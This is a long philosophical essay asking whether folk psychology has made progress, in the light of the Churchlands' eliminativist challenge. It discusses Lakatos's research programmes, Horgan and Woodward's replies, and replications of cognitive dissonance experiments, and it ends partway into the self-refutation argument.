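# Has folk psychology made progress? The Churchlands' eliminativist challenge and the evidence

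## Folk psychology and the Churchlands' case against it

Folk psychology is the everyday framework in which people explain and predict behaviour by citing beliefs, desires, intentions, fears and similar states. If a woman sets her alarm for five in the morning, her husband can explain that she wants to catch the early train and believes she will catch it if she gets up at five. He can say this without knowing anything about her brain, and he can also predict that she will stay in bed if she hears that the train is cancelled.

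The belief and the desire in this explanation each combine an attitude (believing, wanting) with a proposition, which a "that" clause can express. She believes *that* rising at five will get her to the train, and she wants it to be the case *that* she catches it. Philosophers follow Bertrand Russell in calling such states propositional attitudes. Hoping, fearing and intending are also propositional attitudes, and one person may hope that a proposition is true while another fears that it is.

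In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) defended eliminative materialism, the view that folk psychology is so mistaken that states such as beliefs do not exist and a better theory will displace it. He expected that theory to come from neuroscience. He and his wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland, became the best-known defenders of the view. Part of his case is the historical claim that people today explain one another hardly any better than the ancient Greeks did, and this claim can be checked, unlike much of the philosophy of mind.

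### Why Churchland calls it a theory

Only something that makes claims about the world can turn out false, so Churchland first argues that folk psychology is an empirical theory. He finds resistance to this idea surprising, since common sense has produced plenty of theories before. People once thought it obvious that a moving object left to itself soon comes to rest, and that the sphere of the heavens turns once a day. He thinks everyone now recognises these as theories mainly because everyone knows they are false.

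His main argument starts from the success of ordinary explanation. People predict and explain one another with great facility. An explanation, as Churchland understands it, presupposes some law, however rough, that connects the explaining conditions with the thing they explain. People who explain the alarm clock by a belief and a desire must therefore have a tacit grasp of laws that link beliefs and desires to action. He writes several of them out. One concerns fear: whoever fears that something is the case desires that it not be the case. With F(x, p) for "x fears that p" and D(x, p) for "x desires that p", the law reads:

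∀x ∀p [ F(x, p) → D(x, ¬p) ]

Another covers the alarm clock. If a person desires p, believes that p will come about if q does, and is able to bring q about, then the person brings q about, so long as no conflicting desire or preferred strategy gets in the way. Write B for believing, A for being able to bring something about and M for actually bringing it about, and leave the "so long as" clause understood:

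∀x ∀p ∀q [ ( D(x, p) ∧ B(x, q → p) ∧ A(x, q) ) → M(x, q) ]

Here p stands for the woman catching the train and q for her getting up at five. Churchland defends the escape clause by pointing out that the classical gas law needs one too, since it fails at very high pressures and densities.

He then sets these laws beside a law of mechanics. An object of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m:

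∀x ∀f ∀m [ ( Mass(x, m) ∧ Force(x, f) ) → Acceleration(x, f/m) ]

The phrase "has a mass in kilograms of …" is incomplete until someone supplies a number, just as "believes that …" is incomplete until someone supplies a proposition. The law of mechanics relates numbers by division, an arithmetical relation. The law about fear relates propositions by negation, a logical relation, and the law about action relates them by the conditional "if q then p". The law of mechanics generalises over all numbers, and the other two generalise over all propositions. Churchland concludes that folk psychology differs in structure from mathematical physics only in the abstract objects it uses. He also infers that intentionality, the "aboutness" that many philosophers had thought set mental states apart from anything physical, is a structural feature of a set of concepts, and that physics has concepts with the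 same structure.

The parallel shows that everyday generalisations can take the form of laws. To conclude that people rely on those laws when they understand one another, Churchland also needs his premise that every explanation presupposes a law.

Two old problems look different if Churchland is right. One is how anyone knows that other people have minds. Churchland rejects the answer that each person reasons by analogy from their own case, because that would be generalising from a single instance. He says the belief that another person has beliefs and desires is an explanatory hypothesis like any other, supported by how well it explains what that person goes on to do. A Martian with a quite different psychology could reach the same conclusion about humans by applying the same laws to their behaviour.

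The other problem is introspection, the knowledge people seem to have of their own minds by looking inward. Many people would say they cannot be wrong about having beliefs, because they find them when they look inward. Churchland answers that an introspective judgement is a learned habit of responding to one's inner states with the concepts one has, so it can be no more trustworthy than those concepts. People in antiquity, for example, were certain they saw a sphere of stars turning above them, but their concept of the heavens was wrong.

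Theory-theory is the view that people understand one another by using a body of principles that works like a theory. Many of its supporters think that this theory is true. Its chief rival, simulation theory, holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other's place, with little or no theory. If simulation theorists are right, Churchland's opening step fails as he states it, though eliminativism might survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, eliminativism strictly requires only that people have concepts of mental states, that those concepts attribute certain properties to the states, and that nothing real has those properties. An older version of the entry notes that cherubs figure in no explanatory theory, which is no reason to think they might exist. The historical part of Churchland's case is harder to adapt, because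 failing to improve over the centuries is a fault in a theory but much less clearly a fault in a habit of imagining oneself in another's place.

### Scope, stagnation and isolation

Paul Churchland grants that folk psychology explains and predicts a good deal. He thinks this success has kept people from assessing it properly, and in his own assessment he makes three charges against it.

Paul Churchland's charge about scope is that folk psychology leaves most mental phenomena unexplained. His examples include mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence between individuals, and the function of sleep, which takes up a third of people's lives. He also lists the ability to catch a fly ball on the run or hit a moving car with a snowball, how vision builds a three-dimensional scene from small differences between two flat retinal images, the variety of perceptual illusions,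 and the speed with which memory finds what is relevant. He says folk psychology "sheds negligible light" on all of these.

Churchland treats learning separately because he thinks folk psychology cannot explain it even in principle. Folk psychology describes learning as storing and handling propositional attitudes. But infants have to learn how to form and handle a rich stock of these attitudes, and an account that takes this ability for granted cannot explain how they acquire it. Animals and infants also learn a great deal before or without language, and he calls this by far the most common kind of learning in nature. He acknowledges a possible reply from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued in 1975 that thought has a language-like form from birth. If Fodor is right, the argument about learning loses most of its force, but the other failures on Churchland's list are unaffected.

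Churchland argues that explanatory failures on this scale show folk psychology to be at best superficial, though they do not yet show that it is false. In his view, they also raise the suspicion that its successes owe more to selective use and generous interpretation than to real insight. Among his critics, the philosophers Terence Horgan and James Woodward objected in a 1985 reply, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a theory can leave many things unexplained without being radically mistaken about the things it does explain.

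The stagnation charge is that folk psychology has not improved in content or success for at least twenty-five centuries. According to Churchland, people once used it to explain much of nature, so that the wind could be angry and the river generous. They meant this literally, since they made sacrifices to change the moods of the gods. Only in the last two or three thousand years have people confined such explanations to human beings and the higher animals. Even there, Churchland sees little progress. The Greeks used essentially the same framework we use today, Churchland writes, and "we are negligibly better at explaining human behavior in its terms than was Sophocles."

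In that sentence, Churchland claims that people use the same concepts and principles as the Greeks did, and that they explain no more with them. Either claim could be true without the other. A community might keep its concepts and become more skilful in applying them, or add new concepts and explain nothing better. Churchland asserts both claims in a few lines and supports neither with a comparison of ancient and modern explanations. Borrowing terms from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, he calls folk psychology a "stagnant or degenerating research program", roughly a line of theories that has stopped predicting anything new.

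The isolation charge is that the categories of folk psychology do not fit those of the natural sciences, and Churchland suspects that it is the most damaging of the three. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory, physiology and neuroscience together form a single, mutually supporting account of what human beings are made of and how they came to be. That account already explains a good deal about the senses and the control of movement, but it does not include belief and desire. Churchland sees no prospect of reduction, which would mean matching the terms and laws of folk psychology to those of a more basic theory. Folk psychology reminds him of how alchemy must have looked while chemistry was taking shape, though he cannot rule a reduction out.

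The three charges depend on one another. A theory with no failures would not need to develop, so folk psychology's lack of progress counts against it only because it leaves so much unexplained. A theory with many failures and a poor history may still deserve patience if it fits well with neighbouring theories, or if an established science seems likely to explain why it works. The isolation charge denies that folk psychology has either kind of support. A defender therefore need not answer all three charges. Good evidence that everyday psychology has improved, or that belief and desire correspond to something in the brain, would weaken the whole case considerably, even if citing beliefs never explained how someone catches a fly ball.

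The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a further argument to the Churchlands, an induction from other folk theories. Folk physics, folk biology and folk ideas about disease all proved badly wrong. The mind is a harder subject, so it would be odd if common sense had got the mind right. The argument has some weight, but it treats all folk theories as alike. People have had far more practice at predicting other people than at predicting planets, and they find out quickly when they are wrong about other people.

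After setting out the three charges, Churchland says that any theory of this description must be "a serious candidate for outright elimination", and that he can insist on nothing stronger for the moment. Less than a page later, he summarises his reasoning as showing that folk psychology is a theory and "quite probably a false one". His opening definition of eliminative materialism is stronger still, since it describes folk psychology as a radically false theory that completed neuroscience will eventually displace. Even if all three charges are correct, they support only the first and most cautious of these claims.

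### Elimination and its alternatives

A new scientific theory can change our understanding of something or lead us to conclude that it never existed. The philosopher Steven Savitt drew this distinction in the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with light and demons. When physicists came to understand electromagnetic radiation, they gave up many old ideas about light but kept light itself, identifying it with a form of the radiation. Nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to be called a demon, so people concluded that demons had never existed. Eliminative materialists expect us to reach the same conclusion about beliefs.

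Churchland uses the same idea to sort the main positions on mind and body. He treats each as a forecast of what will happen to folk psychology when neuroscience is complete:

- The identity theorist expects a smooth reduction. Each kind of mental state will turn out to be a kind of brain state, and belief will survive as light did.
- The dualist expects no reduction, on the ground that folk psychology describes a separate domain that is not physical.
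- The functionalist also expects no reduction, for a different reason. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by what it is made of. Brains, and perhaps machines of quite different materials, could share the same organisation, so no theory of one material could replace the description of what they share.
- The eliminative materialist expects no reduction because folk psychology is too confused and too inaccurate for anything in the brain to match it.

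Churchland complains that everyone on this list except the eliminativist takes the basic truth of folk psychology for granted. He also notes that an eliminativist can agree with the functionalist that abstract organisation is what matters about a mind. They disagree over whether the right description of that organisation will resemble a system of beliefs and desires.

Paul Churchland sketches what might replace folk psychology, to weaken the sense that no alternative is conceivable. In one sketch, neuroscientists describe a person's cognitive state as a figure in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how such figures move and change. A sentence that the person would sincerely assert is then a one-dimensional projection of the figure, as a shadow is a projection of a solid. It carries some information about the underlying state but leaves out most of it. In a stranger sketch, people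 link their brains with artificial versions of the corpus callosum, the bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. At a conservative estimate of one binary signal per fibre per second, the natural bundle carries more than 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. People linked this way might have no use for sentences, or for states modelled on them.

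These are admitted speculations, but they bring out the difference between folk psychology as a theory and as an everyday practice, which matters for any claim about progress. Churchland allows that neuroscience might eliminate beliefs from the scientific account of the mind while ordinary people went on talking as before, since "old ways die hard". Everyday practice could therefore persist unchanged after its theory had failed, so the fact that everyone still speaks of beliefs is poor evidence that beliefs exist.

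There are many possible outcomes between the fate of light and the fate of demons. A science may keep some of a theory's categories, rework others and drop a few. Revisionary materialism is the view that this will happen to our categories for the mind. A category can also pick out real things and still be useless to science. Weeds exist, yet botanists have no use for the category, because it groups plants by what gardeners dislike. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has argued something similar about emotion, a category he thinks lumps together automatic reactions such as fear with states such as jealousy that depend on quite different mechanisms. William Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021), insists on distinguishing such proposals from eliminative materialism proper, which claims that the categories it rejects have no members.

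Apart from the Churchlands' own work, the best-known case against belief is Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Stich argued that psychologists should stop classifying mental states as folk psychology does, by what they are about. He objected that this classification is vague, ignores differences that affect what a state causes, and fails for small children and people with severe mental illness, whose states often match no proposition that an observer could confidently assign. He proposed classifying states instead by their form, meaning the syntactic or physical properties that determine what they cause. He recognised that this would not prove that beliefs are unreal, since chairs and clothes are real without being scientific categories. In the 1990s he withdrew his support for eliminativism. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he did so because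 nobody has a principled way to say how badly a theory must misdescribe a thing before one should conclude that the thing does not exist, a problem that is just as serious for those who say that beliefs are real.

### The ancestry of the view and Patricia Churchland's part in it

The idea was older than the Churchlands. C. D. Broad considered it in 1925 and dismissed it as self-contradictory, arguing that being mistaken about the mind is itself a mental state. In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars suggested that people's conception of their own minds comes from a theoretical framework inherited from their culture. He thought the framework broadly correct, but such a framework could in principle be wrong. W. V. O. Quine asked in 1960 why anyone should posit mental states in addition to the bodily states that exist anyway, but then doubted that eliminating mental states really differed from explaining them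 as physical ones. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1963 that common-sense psychology might be radically false. Two years later Richard Rorty compared sensations to demons but also said that they are brain processes, which left readers unsure whether he was denying that sensations exist or identifying them with brain processes. James Cornman named the view in a critical discussion in 1968. Paul Churchland knew this tradition at first hand, since Sellars supervised his doctorate at Pittsburgh.

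Patricia Churchland came to the question by studying neuroscience. While teaching philosophy at Manitoba, she attended lectures with first-year medical students, dissected a human brain and joined neurologists on their weekly rounds, as she recounts in *Patricia Smith Churchland* (2024), an autobiographical chapter for the Society for Neuroscience. Her book *Neurophilosophy* (1986) argued that philosophers should not ignore the brain, which most of them, being functionalists, then regarded as an engineering detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* treats the book as a major turning point in philosophers' interest in neuroscience. Her version of the isolation charge was that beliefs seem to have the structure of sentences, while nothing in the firing of neurons looks like a sentence. She still considered psychology useful, and told the interviewer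 Richard Marshall that neuroscientists depend on psychological experiments for precise descriptions of what they have to explain.

Patricia Churchland's later account of eliminativism is much milder than the 1981 paper. In an interview with Mölder (2015), *Neuroscience Is Relevant for Philosophy*, she described the basic idea as a prediction that some everyday concepts of the mind might change, as everyday concepts of physics and chemistry did when those subjects became experimental. She said that eliminativism had never claimed the categories of consciousness, goal, fear or anger would disappear. Its target, she said, was a notion of belief that ties every belief to a sentence, which cannot be right for the knowledge of animals and of humans without speech. A rat knows its way home, and its knowledge appears to be more like a map than a statement. "I wish now that we never used the word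 'eliminate'," she told Mölder, explaining that the word was already current and that she and Paul Churchland, then unknown philosophers in Manitoba, had felt in no position to replace it.

This clarification is fair on several points. Paul Churchland said in 1981 that he was exploring a possibility and that reduction might yet succeed. He aimed chiefly at the propositional attitudes, and he complained that philosophers modelled all thought on language. Patricia Churchland also did not invent the milder reading late in life. In 1988 she remarked that nobody could know in advance how far the revision would go. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, uses this remark as one piece of evidence to argue that eliminativists were always recommending the method of letting successful science decide which concepts to keep. The Churchlands also wrote a joint essay, *Intertheoretic Reduction*, to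 defend the possibility that neurobiology will one day explain psychology exhaustively, which suggests they were not certain that there was nothing there to explain.

On other points it is a retreat. In his 1981 paper, Paul Churchland defined his thesis by contrasting displacement with smooth reduction, and he predicted that the correct account of cognition would resemble folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy. That is hard to read as a forecast of only some conceptual change. Fear appears in the first psychological law he gave as a sample of the defective theory. The change is plainest in how the Churchlands use the word "theory". Paul Churchland had claimed a perfect structural parallel between folk psychology and mathematical physics. Patricia Churchland told Mölder that folk psychology is a theory only in a "very, very weak and loose sense", and that anyone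 who disliked the word could say "explanatory framework" instead. She was speaking about her husband's paper, so some of the difference may be between the two of them. In her 2024 chapter, she forecasts that everyday explanations "might eventually be revised, perhaps quite radically".

The two versions call for different evidence. The milder one is hard to refute because almost any change in how people think about memory or self-control would support it, and she counts small changes of that kind in its favour. These changes are a problem for the 1981 version. If ordinary people do adopt better psychological concepts as scientists supply them, then folk psychology can improve, and the claim that it has made no progress since Sophocles is false, at least for the recent past.

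## What would count as progress in folk psychology

Whether borrowing concepts from scientists would count as progress depends on what progress is. Churchland says little about this beyond calling folk psychology "degenerating", a term he took from Imre Lakatos. Some parts of Lakatos's standard suit folk psychology well, but others hardly apply.

### Lakatos's standard

In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) asked what separates science from pseudoscience. Karl Popper had answered that scientists specify in advance which observations would make them give up a theory. Lakatos objected that scientists don't do this. Newton's contemporaries knew that his theory got the motion of the moon wrong, but they kept it. Every theory has failures like this at all times, so failures alone cannot show that a theory is bad.

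Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each a line of theories built around assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up. He called these assumptions the hard core. In Newton's programme, they are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Supporters are free to change the programme's auxiliary hypotheses, which form a protective belt around the hard core. When a planet strays from its predicted path, Newtonians keep the laws and check whether the atmosphere has bent the planet's light. If that does not explain the discrepancy, they may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on the known one and calculate where to look for it.

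A programme also has rules for research. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) divides them into a negative heuristic, which tells researchers what paths to avoid, and a positive heuristic, which tells them what paths to pursue. The negative heuristic rules out attacking the hard core. The positive heuristic gives researchers something to do next even when no experiment has gone wrong.

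Lakatos judged whether a programme was progressing by comparing each theory in the series with the one before it. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory has more empirical content, meaning that it rules out more observable states of affairs. It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of the added content. The programme is degenerating if its supporters change their theories only to accommodate facts already known. Predictions of novel facts count most, meaning facts that nobody had dreamt of or that rival programmes had contradicted. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later, and it did, after both men had died. Lakatos gave Newton's theory no credit for the fact that dropped stones fall, however often people confirm it.

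This standard is hard for folk psychology to meet. People correctly predict every day that a colleague will come to the meeting she agreed to attend, and Churchland accepts that they do. But by Lakatos's standard these successes, like the falling stones, don't count as progress.

Lakatos was more lenient about when to abandon a theory. He thought a scientist could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, and he held that "there is no refutation without a better theory". In 1981 neuroscientists had no rival method for predicting who would come to a meeting. So even if folk psychology was degenerating, Lakatos's standard gave no reason to drop it yet. He also advised patience with young programmes, but that advice hardly applies to folk psychology, which is at least twenty-five centuries old.

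### Does folk psychology fit the standard?

The hard core of folk psychology would be the assumption that people act on what they believe and want. Its protective belt would contain the particular beliefs and desires that people attribute to one another, and the escape clauses in Churchland's laws. Suppose the woman who set her alarm for the early train stays in bed, although the train is running. Her husband will think that she forgot the trip or decided to take a later train, rather than conclude that she has no beliefs.

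So far he resembles the Newtonian with the stray planet. His guess can even have new consequences that he can check. If his wife has forgotten the trip, she will be startled when he mentions it. But he learns only about his wife. The next morning he explains her behaviour with the same general principles, which people have used since antiquity if Churchland is right.

Churchland also described the history of folk psychology as a retreat, because people stopped explaining winds and rivers by their moods. A theory that covers less of the world rules out less, so this looks like degeneration on Lakatos's measure. But narrowing a theory sometimes improves it. *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (Horgan and Woodward, 1985) gives an example from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists tried to explain why metals are shiny and easy to draw into wire by the same factors that explained how metals form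 compounds. Lavoisier's theory dealt only with compounds, and critics at first complained that it left the shininess unexplained. People who stopped attributing moods to winds and rivers similarly lost many false explanations and few, if any, true ones.

A deeper difficulty is that Lakatos compared successive theories, and folk psychology supplies only one if its content has stayed the same since Sophocles. In *Is folk psychology a Lakatosian research program?*, Wringe (2002) argues that it is not a research programme, because it has nothing like a positive heuristic. He is rejecting a view that might appeal to developmental psychologists, some of whom compare a child's growing understanding of minds to a change of scientific theory. He adds that Lakatos's model may suit their purposes badly anyway, since Lakatos treated theorising as a social activity.

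If Wringe is right, folk psychology cannot be a degenerating programme. Churchland could reply that its lack of a positive heuristic is exactly what is wrong with it. The reply has some force, but it makes the long stagnation weaker evidence that folk psychology is false. If researchers work on a theory for generations and discover nothing new, they have reason to suspect it, because a sound theory would probably have led to discoveries. But a theory that nobody works on will stagnate whether or not it is true. Twenty-five centuries without improvement therefore count against folk psychology only to the extent that people were trying to improve its principles. People had strong motives to predict one another, but for that they mostly needed to know about particular individuals.

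### Consumers of generalisations

Horgan and Woodward's reply to the stagnation charge centres on the difference between applying causal generalisations and discovering them. Someone who uses folk psychology usually wants to know why a particular person did a particular thing, and applies principles they already have. They call such a person "a consumer of causal generalizations, not an inventor of them". Historians and detectives are in the same position, and Horgan and Woodward think it inappropriate to judge any of these people by a standard meant for those who try to discover new generalisations.

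Horgan and Woodward support the point with causal judgements that are not about minds. People today judge, as their ancestors did, that a rock shattered a pot, that a camel died for lack of water, or that a sharp blow to the head killed a man. The principles behind these judgements have presumably changed very little in a thousand years, but Horgan and Woodward think it would be ludicrous to conclude from that alone that the judgements are probably false.

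This argument partly defends the truth of folk psychology. It shows that a lack of change does not make folk psychology probably false. It also weakens the Churchlands' argument that folk theories generally turn out wrong, since common sense about rocks and thirst has survived the arrival of science. But physicists can now explain why an impact breaks fired clay, and physiologists can explain why dehydration kills, so confidence in the camel judgement no longer rests on common sense alone. Churchland's isolation charge is that no science has given similar support to judgements about belief. People can also keep using a false theory, as doctors and patients did for many centuries when they explained fevers by an imbalance of bodily fluids. A lack of change is therefore weak evidence for or against a theory's truth.

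The consumer reply comes close to conceding that folk psychology has not made progress. If ordinary people only apply generalisations and never add to them, the content of folk psychology will stay the same. Horgan and Woodward seem aware of this, because they argue separately that everyday explanation has improved in recent centuries. Their reply also allows for two kinds of improvement that don't require ordinary people to invent anything. Consumers may become more skilful at applying the principles they have, as a detective does over a career. They may also adopt better principles from others, most obviously scientists.

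### Who gets the credit?

Many research psychologists explain behaviour by states that closely resemble beliefs and desires. We can call their work scientific belief-desire psychology, to distinguish it from what ordinary people say and think. Horgan and Woodward point out that such theories have led to surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. They accuse Churchland of arguing as if the stagnation of folk psychology were a reason to reject any theory modelled on it. They say this is like rejecting every physical theory that uses central forces because ordinary notions of pushing and pulling have not progressed.

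The comparison is apt, but it also limits what Horgan and Woodward can claim. Newton's success did not make everyday talk of pushing and pulling a progressive theory. We cannot automatically credit common sense with the achievements of the science if we do not automatically hold the failings of common sense against the science.

Progress in folk psychology is hard to define partly because the term has several meanings. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) distinguishes internal from external senses. In the internal sense, folk psychology is a body of information in people's heads that enables them to describe, explain and predict one another. They need not be able to state it, just as speakers of a language usually cannot state its grammar. In the external sense, it is either the set of platitudes about the mind that nearly everyone accepts or a more abstract theory from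 which those platitudes follow. One of the paper's sample platitudes is that someone who believes all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous.

Progress would take a different form in each case. If folk psychology is a set of platitudes, it improves when ordinary people come to accept better ones. If it is the abstract theory behind the platitudes, a philosopher could improve it while everyone else went on as before. But several such theories might organise the platitudes equally well, and then nobody could say which of them had failed to progress for twenty-five centuries. If folk psychology is information in people's heads, a published discovery changes it only once people have learned to use the discovery when they judge others.

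Stich and Ravenscroft also suggest that what people have in their heads might be a list of steps for making predictions, like a recipe. This possibility is awkward for Churchland. A list of steps contains no claims, so it cannot be false, though it can work well or badly. Folk psychology could then become more successful without becoming truer.

Everyday speech is an unreliable guide to progress in folk psychology. In *Folk Psychology Revisited*, Hartner (2016) distinguishes mindreading, which is working out what other people think and will do, from the language people use to describe it. Speakers often pick up a term without fully grasping the concept, as when someone says "old-timer's disease" for Alzheimer's disease. The spread of a psychological word is therefore weak evidence that people understand each other better.

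Researchers also disagree about whether belief is still a folk concept once scientists adopt it. Derek Penn, a critic of research on animal minds, thinks it is. He complained in 2012 that most researchers who ask whether animals understand other minds are practising "comparative folk psychology". He wrote that they report that chimpanzees know what their groupmates know, without trying to specify the computation or brain process involved.

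Hochstein, in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, argues against Penn that a concept becomes scientific when scientific theory and experiment inform its use. Time, space and motion were everyday concepts before there was a science of physics, but nobody calls modern physics folk physics. Physicists changed what one may infer from these concepts. For example, people ordinarily assume that two events either happen at the same time or do not, and modern physics has dropped that assumption. Hochstein thinks psychologists have changed the concept of belief in the same way, for example in the theory of planned behaviour, which combines beliefs and intentions with social norms and a person's sense of control. He adds that being false does not make a theory a folk theory. Newtonian mechanics is still science, although quantum mechanics has replaced it as the best physical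 theory.

Hochstein has the stronger argument about classification, but his conclusion does little to help someone who wants to show that folk psychology has progressed. If scientific use makes a concept scientific, then discoveries made with it belong to scientific psychology. Penn's view does help, though he presumably did not intend it to. If researchers on animal minds are practising folk psychology, then everything they discover counts as progress in folk psychology. Eliminativists also cannot consistently treat belief-based research as folk psychology when it fails and as something else when it succeeds.

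Who gets credit for a discovery matters a great deal to the charge that folk psychology has stagnated, but much less to whether beliefs exist. Horgan and Woodward distinguish the general principles of folk psychology from what they call its existential thesis, the claim that people really have the beliefs and desires that others commonly attribute to them. A discovery that depends on the existence of beliefs supports this thesis, whoever makes it. But only a change in what ordinary people think, expect or do can show that the everyday practice has improved.

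Social psychology is a good place to look for such discoveries, because social psychologists explain actions by attitudes, beliefs and intentions and test their explanations by experiment. One of Churchland's main arguments, that the brain does not think by manipulating sentences, largely doesn't apply to their work, because an experimenter can trace a student's decision to something she believed without taking any view of how her brain stores the belief. Even if many of the field's explanations proved inaccurate, we might still conclude that beliefs exist, just as physicists corrected their theories of light without concluding that light doesn't exist.

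### A test case: cognitive dissonance

Horgan and Woodward cite cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957, as an important example of a theory that uses folk-psychological concepts. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when things they know or believe conflict, and Festinger thought they often relieve it by changing their minds.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, derived a prediction from the theory in a few steps. Suppose a man believes one thing and says the opposite in public. His knowledge of what he believes clashes with his knowledge of what he said. Any reward he received for saying it fits with having said it, because it gives him a reason. Let D be the sum of everything that clashes with his statement, and C the sum of everything that fits with it. The amount of dissonance then depends on the ratio

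D / (D + C)

If D is 4, for example, raising C from 1 to 4 lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.5. A larger reward should therefore produce less dissonance, and so less pressure to change the private opinion to match the public statement. People whose reward was barely enough to make them speak should change their minds most.

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, and another half-hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to tell the next participant, who was actually a woman working for the researchers, that the tasks had been enjoyable. He paid some of these students one dollar and others twenty. A control group told nobody anything. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been,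 from −5 to +5.

| Group (20 students each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 |
| One dollar | +1.35 |
| Twenty dollars | −0.05 |

The students who received one dollar rated the tasks significantly higher than either of the other groups. The researchers also checked whether these students had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. Raters who listened to the conversations without knowing what each student was paid found no sign of this.

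By Lakatos's standard this was a novel prediction. The psychologist Herbert Kelman had reasoned in 1953 that a larger reward should produce a larger change of opinion. The result also does not follow from the everyday principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want. It was not entirely unanticipated, however, because Kelman's own data had suggested the opposite of what he predicted. Those data were inconclusive because more people complied when the reward was larger, which made the groups hard to compare.

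The evidence was also thin. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 of their 71 students, seven of them from the one-dollar group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. Removing people who resist an instruction can exaggerate an effect of this kind, because they may also be the least likely to change their minds.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger test, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Rather than repeating the 1959 experiment, it adapted a 1983 study from the same tradition that had only ten participants in each group and varied freedom of choice instead of money. In most of the 39 laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminded one group that they were free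 to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other university policies.

Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions. After writing in favour of the policy, students averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it on a nine-point scale of support. The standardised difference, which is the gap between groups in units of the typical spread of scores, was −0.03. Earlier meta-analyses had put the effect at between 0.51 and 0.81. Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for the unpopular policy did shift opinion slightly, with a standardised difference of 0.26.

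Vaidis and colleagues also found that students who argued against their own views felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote on other topics, which fits the theory. But among students free to refuse, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to the policy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort makes people change their minds.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the same data in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, using the students' own reports of how free they had felt. Students who wrote against their views shifted their attitudes towards what they had written only if they reported feeling very free. This supports the original idea, but more weakly than an experiment would, because the feelings of freedom were not randomly assigned. Students who minded higher fees less may also have felt freer when they argued for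 them.

Belief-desire psychology therefore deserves less credit for dissonance than it seemed to in 1985. The small shift after writing has held up best, but it is also what common sense could most easily have predicted, because people who spend several minutes listing arguments for a policy may well persuade themselves. The surprising claim was that people change their minds more when they have less outside reason for what they said. The 2024 experiment found no support for this when the outside reason was a lack of choice, and it did not test payment.

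The disappointing result is not strong evidence against the existence of beliefs, either, because the rival explanation, that students persuaded themselves, also refers to beliefs and attitudes, as Festinger's does. In Lakatos's terms, the result damages only the protective belt. A defender who relies on this must accept that a success for one theory of attitude change would also have given only limited support to the hard core.

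### Four tests

Folk psychology is partly a set of claims and partly a skill, and scientists have borrowed its concepts for their own purposes. Lakatos's standard covers only some of this, so the evidence has to meet several tests.

The content of folk psychology has changed if people now explain one another using concepts or principles that earlier people lacked. A new word is not enough, because the change has to affect which explanations people accept or what they expect others to do. To count as progress, the change must also be an improvement, since a community can replace a good explanation with a fashionable one.

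Better prediction would be more direct evidence of progress, but it has to be compared with how well people could predict without folk psychology. Stich and Ravenscroft observe that almost everyone predicts that a motorist approaching a red light will stop, and is almost always right. But someone who knew only how motorists usually behave, and had never heard of beliefs, would do just as well. Folk psychology has progressed if its advantage over predictions based only on usual behavior has grown.

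Lakatos asked for new discoveries. Each should confirm a surprising prediction that depends on belief-like or desire-like states, and the result should hold up when other researchers repeat the experiment. Such discoveries support the reality of beliefs and desires, but they count as progress in folk psychology only once ordinary people use them.

Churchland cared most about whether folk psychology fits with other sciences, but the parties disagree about how close the fit must be. He looked for a reduction to neuroscience. Horgan and Woodward think this is too strict, because each particular belief could be an event in the brain even if no law linked kinds of belief to kinds of brain event. Hochstein describes an even looser connection. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal in a squid's nerve fibre without identifying the molecular mechanism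 that produces it. From these equations, later researchers knew what any proposed mechanism had to explain. Psychologists who describe behaviour in terms of beliefs could likewise show neuroscientists what their mechanisms must explain, whether or not anyone ever finds a belief in the brain.

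## Arguments that no evidence could show beliefs and desires to be unreal

Many philosophers think that no evidence, whether from tests like these or from discoveries about the brain, could show that beliefs are unreal. If they are right, history and experiment could still show whether people have become better at understanding one another.

### Self-refutation

The most familiar of these arguments is that nobody can deny the existence of beliefs without contradicting herself. Rosenberg, in *How to be an Eliminativist*, names it as one of the three main reasons why philosophers still resist eliminativism. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, sets out a simple version in roughly these steps:

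1. The eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
2. So she believes that there are no beliefs.
3. So there is at least one belief.
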